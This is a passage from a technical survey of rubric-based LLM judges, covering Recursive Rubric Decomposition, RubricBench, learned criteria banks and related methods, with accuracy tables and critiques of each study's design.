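w·μ is the weighted sum of the edges. Σ is a matrix that describes how noisy each criterion is and how strongly the criteria's errors are correlated, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the total. The bound falls as the ratio grows, so useful criteria should add more to the numerator than to the denominator.

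With m equally weighted criteria that share the same edge μ, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ, the ratio is

mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

It grows in proportion to the number of criteria if they are uncorrelated, but can never exceed μ²/(σ²ρ) if they are correlated. The table uses a normal approximation to illustrate this for invented criteria that are each right 60% of the time.

| Number of criteria | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, errors correlated at 0.3 |
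|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 63% |
| 20 | 82% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% |

Going from seven criteria to 20 adds 11 points if the criteria's errors are independent, but about one point if the errors are correlated. Shen and colleagues compare correlated criteria to two blood tests that both detect inflammation. If both tests are positive, they aren't two independent pieces of evidence for a diagnosis.

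Criteria with a negative edge do more damage. Suppose five of the 20 independent criteria are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they reward an attractive feature of bad answers. Accuracy then falls from 82% to about 68%. Filtering helps because removing those five criteria brings accuracy back up to 79%.

The theory shows which changes should help, but it can't predict accuracy. For the 20 independent criteria in the table, the bound only limits the error rate to 66%, while the actual rate is about 18%. The theory also assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, which may not be true when a language model writes the criteria.

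### Splitting and filtering

The method builds a new rubric for each question:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes yes/no criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones. A criterion that most answers meet rarely helps to choose between them.
3. A misalignment filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, over one from GPT-4o.
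4. Further prompts check whether a new criterion contradicts an existing one or shares at least 70% of its meaning with one. If so, it is out.
5. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the lists start with an average of 7.4 criteria and level off at about 20 by the third round.

The method takes a lot of computation. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that reproducing it on 1,147 pairs took 9,176 sample answers, 13,981 calls to split criteria and 273,232 judgements of whether a sample answer met a criterion. That is about 238 judgements per pair before the judge scores either of the two answers being compared. Branch-Solve-Merge takes about 12 calls in all. However, the rubric depends only on the question, so a developer who compares many answers to the same question needs to generate it only once.

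### Three ways to weight the criteria

Shen and colleagues tried equal weights, weights proposed by the model, as in DnA-Eval, and "whitened uniform" weights. Whitening transforms the criterion scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Weighting the transformed scores equally is the same as weighting the original scores in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a column of ones. This requires only scores on unlabelled answers, whereas the best possible weights, proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, also depend on the unknown edges μ.

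Suppose that two of three criteria are near-duplicates whose scores correlate at 0.8, and that the third is independent. Equal weights give the near-duplicates 67% of the total weight. Whitened weights reduce their share to 60%, but the best weights for three equally useful criteria would reduce it to 53%, so whitening corrects only part of the double counting. It can't help when every pair of criteria has the same correlation, as in the table of invented criteria, because the whitened weights are then equal.

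The correlations are also hard to estimate. With only eight sample answers for 20 criteria, the estimated correlation matrix has no inverse, so the calculation needs either more answers or a further mathematical correction.

### Results

| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
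| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 66.4% | 56.9% | 66.3% |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive, model-proposed weights | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Recursive, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

*Chasing the Tail* is an earlier method that revises criteria until they distinguish between good answers. It did worse than direct judging in three of the four columns, while Recursive Rubric Decomposition did better than direct judging in all four with any of the weights.

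Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what each step added.

| Change | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the writer sample answers | +23.9 | +9.5 | +14.5 | +9.2 |
| Splitting and filtering | +3.2 | +6.5 | +5.1 | +2.3 |
| Whitened instead of equal weights | +3.3 | +2.5 | +3.7 | +2.7 |

The sample answers made the biggest difference in every column. On PPE, they recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy that criteria had lost compared with direct judging. Splitting and filtering the criteria then raised the method's accuracy above that of direct judging.

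Fewer ties could also explain some of the later gains. Longer lists of criteria produce fewer ties, and unequal weights reduce them further. If ties count as errors, breaking them at random raises accuracy by half a point for every 1% of pairs that tie. A tie rate of 5% to 7% under equal weights would then explain the whole benefit of whitening. Model-proposed weights also break ties, and they achieved more than half of that benefit in each column.

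This explanation fits what Qian and colleagues found when they changed only the weights. Their baseline used importance scores of 1 to 5, which already break many ties, and switching to whitened weights brought no consistent gain.

The choice of stopping point may have slightly inflated the JudgeBench results. Shen and colleagues tried stopping after 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejections on the same test set, and 15 gave the highest accuracy with all three kinds of weights. Between 15 and 20 rejections, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. The researchers conclude that whitening protects against the noise that extra correlated criteria add. The 6.8-point lead of whitened over equal weights at 20 rejections is the paper's best evidence for whitening, though it too could partly reflect ties.

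### Knowledge from a stronger model

Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues repeated the JudgeBench test with GPT-4o as the judge and sample answers from other sources.

| Source of sample answers | Equal weights | Model-proposed weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
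| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4% | 61.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 60.0% | 60.3% |

Without Gemini, the gain over direct judging falls from 17.7 points to 6.7. With equal weights, it falls to 1.8 points, which is less than one standard error.

The quality of the sample answers seems to matter much more than their variety, although Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing diverse styles of reasoning. In their results, Gemini's answers alone did nearly as well as the mixture, and mixing GPT-4o's answers with those of a weaker model did worse than using GPT-4o's alone.

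On JudgeBench, a better sample answer is often one that solves the problem correctly. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the underlying problems itself and picked the correct answer in 56.57% of pairs, so its accuracy as a judge is limited to about its accuracy as a problem solver. Criteria based on Gemini's solutions can raise that limit, much as GPT-4's reference answers helped LLaMA-2-70B-chat judge mathematics in the Branch-Solve-Merge experiments.

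Shen and colleagues did not run two simple baselines that would have tested this. GPT-4o could have judged the pairs directly with Gemini's sample answers in its prompt, or Gemini could have judged them itself. If either had reached 73%, the criteria would have added only an explanation of the verdict.

This problem is less serious on PPE, where many questions have no single correct answer. The gains there, 6.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-405B, are many times the standard error and are the best evidence that better criteria can improve agreement with people. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on Gemini, because the test of different sample answers covers only JudgeBench. Neither test set has a self-consistency baseline, although the method uses hundreds of calls per question.

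### What the filters assume

The misalignment filter treats GPT-4o's answers as better than Llama3-8B's. They are better on average, but JudgeBench consists of questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong. If GPT-4o's reference answer is wrong and Llama3-8B's is right, the filter will reject a criterion that names the correct solution.

People may also prefer the weaker model's answer for good reasons, such as its brevity or caution. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the filter as a sanity check, and recommend switching it off or using several strong models where such qualities matter.

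They didn't test the method without either filter, so the gain from "splitting and filtering" can't be divided between the two. Qian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from their own method, which splits criteria in a similar way. It first checks that new criteria are clear, relevant and distinct, then tests them on six sample answers of varying quality. Omitting the first check lowered accuracy on all four test sets, including by 2.6 points on JudgeBench and 14 on the chat questions of RM-Bench, though that set appears to contain only 129 pairs. Omitting the test on sample answers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on JudgeBench and 6.2 on RM-Bench, and made almost no difference on one of the other sets.

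In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues chose among revised criteria purely by how they performed on sample answers, favouring those that separated the answers and on which two judges agreed. A criterion can separate answers very well and still have little to do with what the user wanted. Of the revisions chosen this way, 17.84% failed a check of whether they were valid for the task.

### When the list grows too long

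One of the PPE requests is for an email to sell website speed optimisation to online shops, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The first list had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a rule against technical detail. After splitting and filtering there were 30, including requirements for an analogy, case studies, statistics, a sense of urgency and the names of specific technologies. Two cover nearly the same point about search rankings, despite the redundancy filter. Only one concerns brevity, and an email that met the other 29 could not be short.

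In another example, the user asks how many apples are left if there are ten today and one was eaten yesterday. The original criteria all concern the answer, ten, and the reason for it. The method added two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling.

Shen and colleagues warn that splitting criteria too far can produce new ones that track quirks of the sample answers. The splitting rule makes this likely because, if most sample answers do what the user asked, a criterion that checks for this counts as too broad, and the model has to look for something that only a few of them do.

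Even so, these long lists gave the best agreement with people on PPE. Such examples may be rare, or the lists may work partly by rewarding fuller answers, if Chatbot Arena's users tend to like those too. An answer that covers more points will meet more of 30 criteria about content, even if the user doesn't need those points. Shen and colleagues report no test of length bias, so we can't use the results to separate these explanations.

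### Other test sets and newer judges

The method did not predict human preferences about code well. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,785 pairs of programs with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The human labels include ties.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct judging | 60.4% |
| Simple generated criteria | 50.3% |
| Recursive, whitened weights | 51.6% |
| Recursive, model-proposed weights | 55.0% |
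| Recursive, both answers compared on each criterion | 61.8% |

Here the simple criteria lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, similar to the drop on PPE, and the recursive method recovered less than half of that. Whitened weights did worse than model-proposed ones, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found. Weighted totals are almost never equal, which may be a disadvantage when some of the labels are ties.

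Accuracy rose most when the judge compared the two programs on each criterion instead of scoring them separately. Two programs can both meet a requirement for a clear layout, for example, while one is plainly better designed. This version also replaced the weighted sum with another prompt that produces the verdict, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole gain. It beat direct judging by only 1.4 points. The full CriterAlign system reached 66.3%, but it also uses guidance drawn from human votes on other pairs, and direct judging with the same guidance reached 64.4%.

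Both judges that Shen and colleagues used date from 2024 and were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Tan and colleagues had found that OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 80.86% on JudgeBench by judging directly at its highest reasoning setting, 7.6 points more than GPT-4o scored with the full recursive method.

Qian and colleagues tested simple generated criteria on JudgeBench with two newer judges.

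| Judge | Direct judging | Criteria from the question alone | Criteria after reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.14% | 58.57% | 61.43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.14% | 80.57% | 79.43% |

The smaller judge lost 4.6 points with criteria written from the question alone, and the larger one gained 3.4. These differences amount to 16 and 12 pairs out of 350, so chance could explain much of either, but neither judge comes close to GPT-4o's loss of 12.7 points. (Qian and colleagues also list results for Llama-3.1-405B. They are identical to Shen and colleagues' figures, so they are probably copies and not a replication.)

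Writing criteria after reading sample answers had no consistent benefit either. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the judge, it gave higher accuracy than writing them from the question alone on three of Qian and colleagues' six test sets and lower accuracy on the other three. The large drop therefore seems to depend on the judge, the scoring prompt and how ties are treated, as well as on the criteria. Still, *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges do persistently worse with criteria they generate themselves than with human-written ones.

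## RubricBench: no criteria, generated criteria and human-written criteria compared

When one model both writes the criteria and applies them, a wrong verdict could come from either step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong and Tencent built *RubricBench* (March 2026) to separate these two sources of error. It has 1,147 answer pairs, each with a human preference label and a list of human-written yes/no criteria. A judge can decide the same pairs with no criteria, with criteria it generates itself and with the human-written ones.

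Across seven judges, generated criteria raised accuracy by 1.6 to 19 points. Human-written criteria raised it by another 22 to 28. Both gains depend partly on how the researchers selected the pairs.

### Choosing the pairs and writing the criteria

The pairs come from existing preference data, including PPE, RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences from Nvidia. About 37% are general chat, 24% are coding and 24% are science and mathematics, while the rest test instruction following (9%) and safety (7%). Zhang and colleagues considered most of the original pairs too easy, so they kept only those that met at least one of these conditions:

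- The instruction has several requirements, which may be unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, for example, even if the user doesn't ask for that.
- The answer that people rejected looks better on the surface, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error on the pair, such as inventing a step or losing sight of a requirement.

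Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the points in both, and a final check removed contradictions and overlaps. Most lists have four to six criteria.

To generate criteria, the judge reads the instruction and writes a checklist in a single prompt. It then marks each criterion as met or failed for both answers and names a winner in one response. No code adds up the marks, so the judge can choose the answer that meets fewer criteria. The judge marks the answers and names a winner in the same way when it uses the human-written list.

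### Results for seven judges

| Judge | No criteria | Generated | Human-written | Gain from generated criteria | Further gain from human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 3.1 | 22.1 |
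| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 1.6 | 27.3 |

Without DeepSeek-v3.2, the average gain from generated criteria is 3.5 points. The standard error is about 1.5 points for each accuracy figure and each gain, so the four smallest gains are only one to two standard errors. All seven gains are positive, but they come from the same pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

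Every pair has a winner, so guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points below that when judging directly, so something about these pairs led them to the wrong answer. DeepSeek gained 19 points with generated criteria, but more than half of that gain only brought it up to chance. About two thirds of the gain came from general chat, where its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 61.3%. Its accuracy on science and mathematics stayed at about 56%. Generated criteria seem to have helped DeepSeek mainly by stopping it from choosing the more impressive-looking answer.

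The gain also depends on how the criteria are generated. With Gemini-3-Flash, two other published methods, Auto-Rubric and RocketEval, scored 56.8% and 56.6%, nearly the same as direct judging.

### Missing and unneeded criteria

To see what generated lists lack, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human-written ones. A language model counted two criteria as a match only if essentially the same answers would meet each one. Recall is the share of human-written criteria with at least one match. The comparison covers five methods, including TICK, CheckEval and OpenRubrics, whose prompts produced the three-way results for at least some of the judges.

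| Method | Average number of criteria | Recall of human-written criteria | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the longest lists of generated criteria miss about half of what people thought essential. CheckEval may have the highest recall because it starts from general qualities that people chose.

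Zhang and colleagues call the last column the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose people wrote five criteria and a model wrote 15, including an exact match for each of the five. Recall would be 100%, but 67% of the generated criteria would have no match. The figures for the long lists therefore partly reflect their length. The matching is also imperfect, since people agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

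In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary and how rigid each criterion was. It gave 17.9% of generated criteria the lowest score for necessity, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones. It also rated more of the generated criteria as extremely rigid (12.8% against 7.7%), for example because they required exact wording. These differences are modest. Missing criteria probably do more harm than unneeded ones, and the benchmark's examples fit this explanation.

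In one of them, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. These are the two lists and the verdicts they lead to:

| | Human-written criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Handling all cases | The answer must say that this is unrealistic | The answer must do it |
| Scope | The answer must state which queries it supports | No limit expected |
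| Code | The code must work for the supported queries | The code must use particular libraries and design patterns |
| Answer A converts some queries but claims to handle all | Reject | Accept |
| Answer B explains the problem and offers a limited version | Accept | Reject |

The generated criteria rest on a literal reading of the request and add technical requirements the user never asked for. Even applying them perfectly would not lead to answer B, because none of them concerns whether the task is possible.

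Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria favour an answer that asks for the rate. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests a similar weakness on a larger scale, using answers that claim more than the evidence for a task supports. Criteria from 11 generators rewarded such answers over honest ones in 8–26% of cases. However, the rate depends on how the researchers verify the answers. Three ways of checking the same answers and scores gave rates from 33.3% to 75.6%.

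### Safety

Generated criteria did worst on the safety pairs. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 33.8% of them without criteria, 31.3% with generated criteria and 95.0% with human-written criteria. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 25% and 29% with three kinds of generated criteria and 91.3% with the human-written ones. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but the gains from human-written criteria are far too large to be due to chance.

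In one example, the user asks for a graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The generated criteria require the details requested, while the human-written ones require a polite, brief refusal. With the human-written criteria, the judge only has to identify which answer refuses, because the people who wrote them have already decided that a refusal is right. The jump in accuracy therefore shows the value of knowing the expected policy, not that the judge has become better at recognising harm.

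### More attempts at writing criteria

The human-written lists went through two drafts and a review, but the generated ones in the main comparison were written in a single attempt, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the models more attempts. Increasing the number of generated lists from four to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

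More human-written criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human-written list and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Even two human-written criteria helped much more than a full generated list. If a model's criteria don't cover whether a task is possible, its next draft of them probably won't either.

### Errors with human-written criteria

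With human-written criteria, most judges still get 15–18% of the pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

- **Ignoring a requirement.** One criterion calls for a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge notes that answer B doesn't provide it, then chooses B for its better explanation.
- **Changing the priorities.** A screenplay must feature a real NFL quarterback. The judge finds that both answers fail this requirement and picks the one that meets more of the others.
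- **Adding a criterion.** Two answers about drinking water meet every criterion, so the judge makes up another reason to prefer one.
- **Reluctance to reject.** When a task is impossible as stated, the judge rewards code that compiles, even if the part that matters is missing.

The last example also uses the SQL request, but here the researchers count choosing answer B as the mistake. They describe both answers differently, so the two examples may use different pairs of answers.

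Weighting the criteria could reduce the first two kinds of error, and Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding. When answers tie, the judge needs either another criterion to separate them or permission to declare a tie.

To separate the quality of the criteria from the judge's skill, they also had two people judge 100 of the pairs.

| Who judges | Generated criteria | Human-written criteria |
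|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 92% |
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |

People using Gemini's criteria did much worse than Gemini using human-written ones. On this sample, switching from Gemini's criteria to human-written ones raised scores by about 30 points for either kind of judge, while replacing Gemini with a person as the judge raised them by 7 to 9. The study didn't test people judging without criteria, so it can't show whether Gemini's criteria misled them or just didn't help.

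### Whether the gains carry over to ordinary pairs

Two of RubricBench's three rules for selecting answer pairs put direct judging at a disadvantage. One keeps pairs in which the worse answer is longer or looks more polished, and the other keeps pairs on which judge models' reasoning has already been faulty. The gains on RubricBench may not carry over to ordinary pairs, because generated checklists had earlier helped on some of LLMBar's misleading pairs but hurt on its ordinary ones.

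In *Support Vector Rubrics*, a second research group (Sun, Li and colleagues at Peking University and the University of Science and Technology of China) compared scoring by generated criteria with direct judging on RubricBench and on ordinary pairs. They found no consistent gain from generated criteria on RubricBench.

| Judge | No criteria | Generated criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% | +7.9 |
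| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | +3.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% | −6.1 |

The average change is 0.2 points. The biggest difference from the original results is in GPT-4o-mini's direct judging, which scored 40.2% in the first test and 56.1% in the second. The two groups used almost identical prompts, and neither paper explains the gap. If the second figure is right, generated criteria made GPT-4o-mini a worse judge.

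Generated criteria clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary preference data. Across 12 parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% when it judged answers directly and 78.5% when it used criteria it had generated. Accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy rose on only two of the 12 parts, precise instructions (67.5% to 70.2%) and one of the two safety sets. The prompt requires the judge to name a winner, so ties can't explain the overall drop, though they might explain the one on JudgeBench.

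*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports similar losses for a small judge trained to use criteria. The judge's accuracy fell from 78.7% without criteria to 71.7% with generated criteria on RewardBench, and from 56.5% to 51.3% on RewardBench 2.

Generated criteria may lead the judge to neglect qualities it would otherwise have noticed. If it already judges a pair well, an incomplete list can lower its accuracy more than raise it. Neither group tested human-written criteria on ordinary pairs, so we don't know how much of their advantage would remain on those pairs.

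### Learning criteria from labelled preferences

Sun and colleagues also matched the human-written criteria on RubricBench, with a method that selects from a bank of 1,024 criteria instead of writing a new list for each question. A model derived the bank from human preference labels.

The model looks at a pair from HelpSteer3 and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. A small neural network then learns which criteria to select, based on the words in the instruction. For answers A and B, the verdict depends on

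F = α₁w₁z₁ + … + αₖwₖzₖ.

Here zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the answers on criterion i. It is 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise, plus 0.25 if A is better on that point or minus 0.25 if B is. The weight wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the instruction. A wins if F is positive. After each round of training, the model examines the pairs that F gets wrong or barely gets right, writes plausible but inferior answers to the same questions, and adds criteria that expose their faults.

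With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human-written criteria and 59.0% for generated ones. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank.

The comparison with generated criteria is uneven, because the method was trained on about 35,000 labelled pairs, including data from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test sets, but the method can still learn from the remaining examples what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer.

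Most of the improvement also seems to come from the learned weights. Accuracy falls from 82.8% to 64.3% when the selected criteria are weighted equally, while using a single criterion per pair still gives 81.5%. Nearly half of the pairs concern code or science, but the method rarely selects criteria about those subjects and relies mostly on general ones, such as whether an answer sticks to what the user requested. It seems to be learning which general qualities to trust more than working out what each question requires. On the 12 ordinary sets, the method averaged 87.2%, almost the same as direct judging.

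### Flaws in the human-written criteria

GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy of 83% with human-written criteria is not an upper limit. The model was right with both human-written and learned criteria on 798 pairs, only with the human-written ones on 155, only with the learned ones on 152, and with neither on 42. If the errors were independent, it would be right with both on about 789 pairs, so the errors overlap little more than they would by chance. If the human-written criteria were close to ideal, the learned ones should mostly fail on the same pairs, but they gave the right answer on 152 of the 194 pairs where the human-written ones failed.

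Sun and colleagues looked at the 152 pairs and found that some human-written criteria stress minor details or reward coverage that the user didn't want. In one pair, the user needed a polite email saying they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human-written criteria favoured a long reply with extra topics because it was more complete, although people preferred the short one. When the user asked for a story, the verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast food.

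The learned criteria can also miss what the user wants. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, they favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text, which the human-written criteria specifically called for. Of the 42 pairs that both methods got wrong, Sun and colleagues attribute 18 to personal taste, 19 to the judge's limited ability and five to labels that are probably wrong.

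Experts' criteria can vary considerably. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading at business schools wrote their own rubrics and often gave the same answer different scores, but they rated all the generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. Such ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in the DnA-Eval experiments. Still, if experts disagree about the criteria, a generated list shouldn't count as wrong merely because it differs from one expert's.

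People also find individual criteria hard to apply consistently. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of students' work often agreed more on an overall rating than on the separate criteria. Preference labels are noisy too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators comparing answers designed to differ in quality chose the better one only 66.9% of the time.

RubricBench reduces this variation by keeping only criteria that two annotators agree on. That makes its lists more reliable than one person's, but it may remove valid points that only one annotator noticed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no criteria may not capture quality in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

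### Better criteria without labelled preferences

Researchers have tried three other ways to improve generated criteria. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, test criteria on answers from a strong and a weak model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for bad answers that meet every criterion. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, show the model that generates the criteria human-written criteria for similar questions. The table compares their results with those of Support Vector Rubrics.

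| Method | Human input | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Vector Rubrics | Labelled preferences | Accuracy on RubricBench | 59.0% | 82.8% |
| Rubricon | None for this test | Accuracy on about half of RubricBench comparisons | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Rubricon | Expert reasoning or answers for two of four data sets | Rank correlation with scores from human-written criteria | 0.359 | 0.428 |
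| RubricArmor | None | Average accuracy on nine other test sets | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| RubricRAG | Human-written criteria for similar questions | Rank correlation with scores from human-written criteria | 0.426 | 0.545 |

The comparison is with simple generated criteria in every row except Rubricon's first, which uses criteria written by an AI agent that chose its own procedure.

In Rubricon, GPT-5.1 writes five lists of criteria for each question and keeps the one that best separates its own answers from those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. It adds criteria for faults the list would miss, then removes any that fail a version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition's misalignment filter or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

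Tkachenko and colleagues calculate Rubricon's 59.8% accuracy only from comparisons in which the two answers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by more than 0.1. They scored the 1,147 pairs three times, which gave 3,441 comparisons, and 1,760 of these qualified. If the method did no better than chance on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 55%. Its 0.5-point lead over the AI agent is also well within the standard error of 1.9 points, and the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. So without labelled preferences, Rubricon barely narrows the gap on RubricBench.

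Its lists do produce scores closer to those from experts' criteria than Recursive Rubric Decomposition does, with an average correlation of 0.428 against 0.393 on four professional, medical and consumer data sets. But the experts' criteria have flaws of their own. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one data set's chemistry questions because the criteria were vague or inconsistent. They also found that the answers people wrote for HealthBench don't score highly on its criteria.

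RubricArmor begins with a simple generated list of criteria. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and another model confirms the fault. The list must then change so that the answer no longer passes. For example, if the only criterion for a question about France's capital is that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a new criterion penalizes the mistake.

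Writing out the bad answer seems to matter, since average accuracy was 77.1% with the full method and 71.7% when the model only described possible faults. The lists hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. However, Yang and colleagues compare RubricArmor only with other ways of generating criteria. Their main results include neither direct judging nor RubricBench, so readers can't tell from them whether repaired criteria are better than none or how close they come to human-written ones.

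RubricRAG is the only one of these methods that gives the model human-written criteria as examples. For a health question, it finds 20 similar questions in HealthBench and includes physicians' criteria for them in the prompt. On 300 questions, the share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated list fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no close match among the physicians' criteria fell from 56% to 42%. But the generated lists became more repetitive, with the share of overly similar pairs rising from 12.6% to 17.0%.

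Part of the improvement may come from showing the model the format. HealthBench uses negative points for mistakes, and without examples the model often confused positive and negative points. In its list for a question about a woman in labour at a rural health post, half of the ten criteria deduct points for doing the right thing. One deducts 2 points from an answer that avoids a definite diagnosis without an examination. Only one of the 12 criteria in the RubricRAG list has this problem. Over all 300 questions, the lists written without examples gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' criteria.

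Examples from random questions raised the average score to 0.397 and the correlation from 0.426 to 0.466. Examples from similar questions raised the correlation only to 0.495 when the model reasoned before writing, as it did with the random examples. With 300 questions, the difference between 0.466 and 0.495 could easily be chance. The published 0.545 comes from switching the model's reasoning off. Tkachenko and colleagues also gave experts' criteria for other questions to Rubricon and saw no improvement, perhaps because its prompt already included detailed advice on writing criteria.

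## C2 and other trained judges: when to follow generated criteria

Most of the judges described so far relied on a prompt alone. Developers can also train a judge by rewarding it when its verdicts match known labels. Such a judge learns to reason before it decides, and often comes up with its own criteria as it does. A separate rubric then has to improve on a judgement that already weighs criteria. The judge also has to detect when the rubric is wrong, which C2, a method from April 2026, trains it to do.

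### Reasoning judges as a baseline

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models as judges, using reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers. The pairs needed no human labels because each matched a good answer with an answer to a distorted version of the instruction, or a correct mathematical solution with an incorrect one. Training rewarded the judge for the right verdict, whatever reasoning led to it.

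Training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, though it still changed its verdict on 27.7% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. In its reasoning, the trained judge outlined criteria, wrote reference answers and rechecked the answers it was comparing.

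Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of their judge with a prompt to plan the evaluation before carrying it out. This version averaged 61.7% over six sets of results, compared with 61.5% for the ordinary reasoning prompt, so the explicit planning step made no overall difference for this judge.

### EvalPlanner

The idea of planning before judging comes from EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. As in Branch-Solve-Merge, the model plans from the instruction before it sees the answers. But the plan can take any form, and the judge doesn't score each criterion in a separate call. For a request to extract a restaurant's name and type from a text, one plan lists three checks and then works out the correct output.

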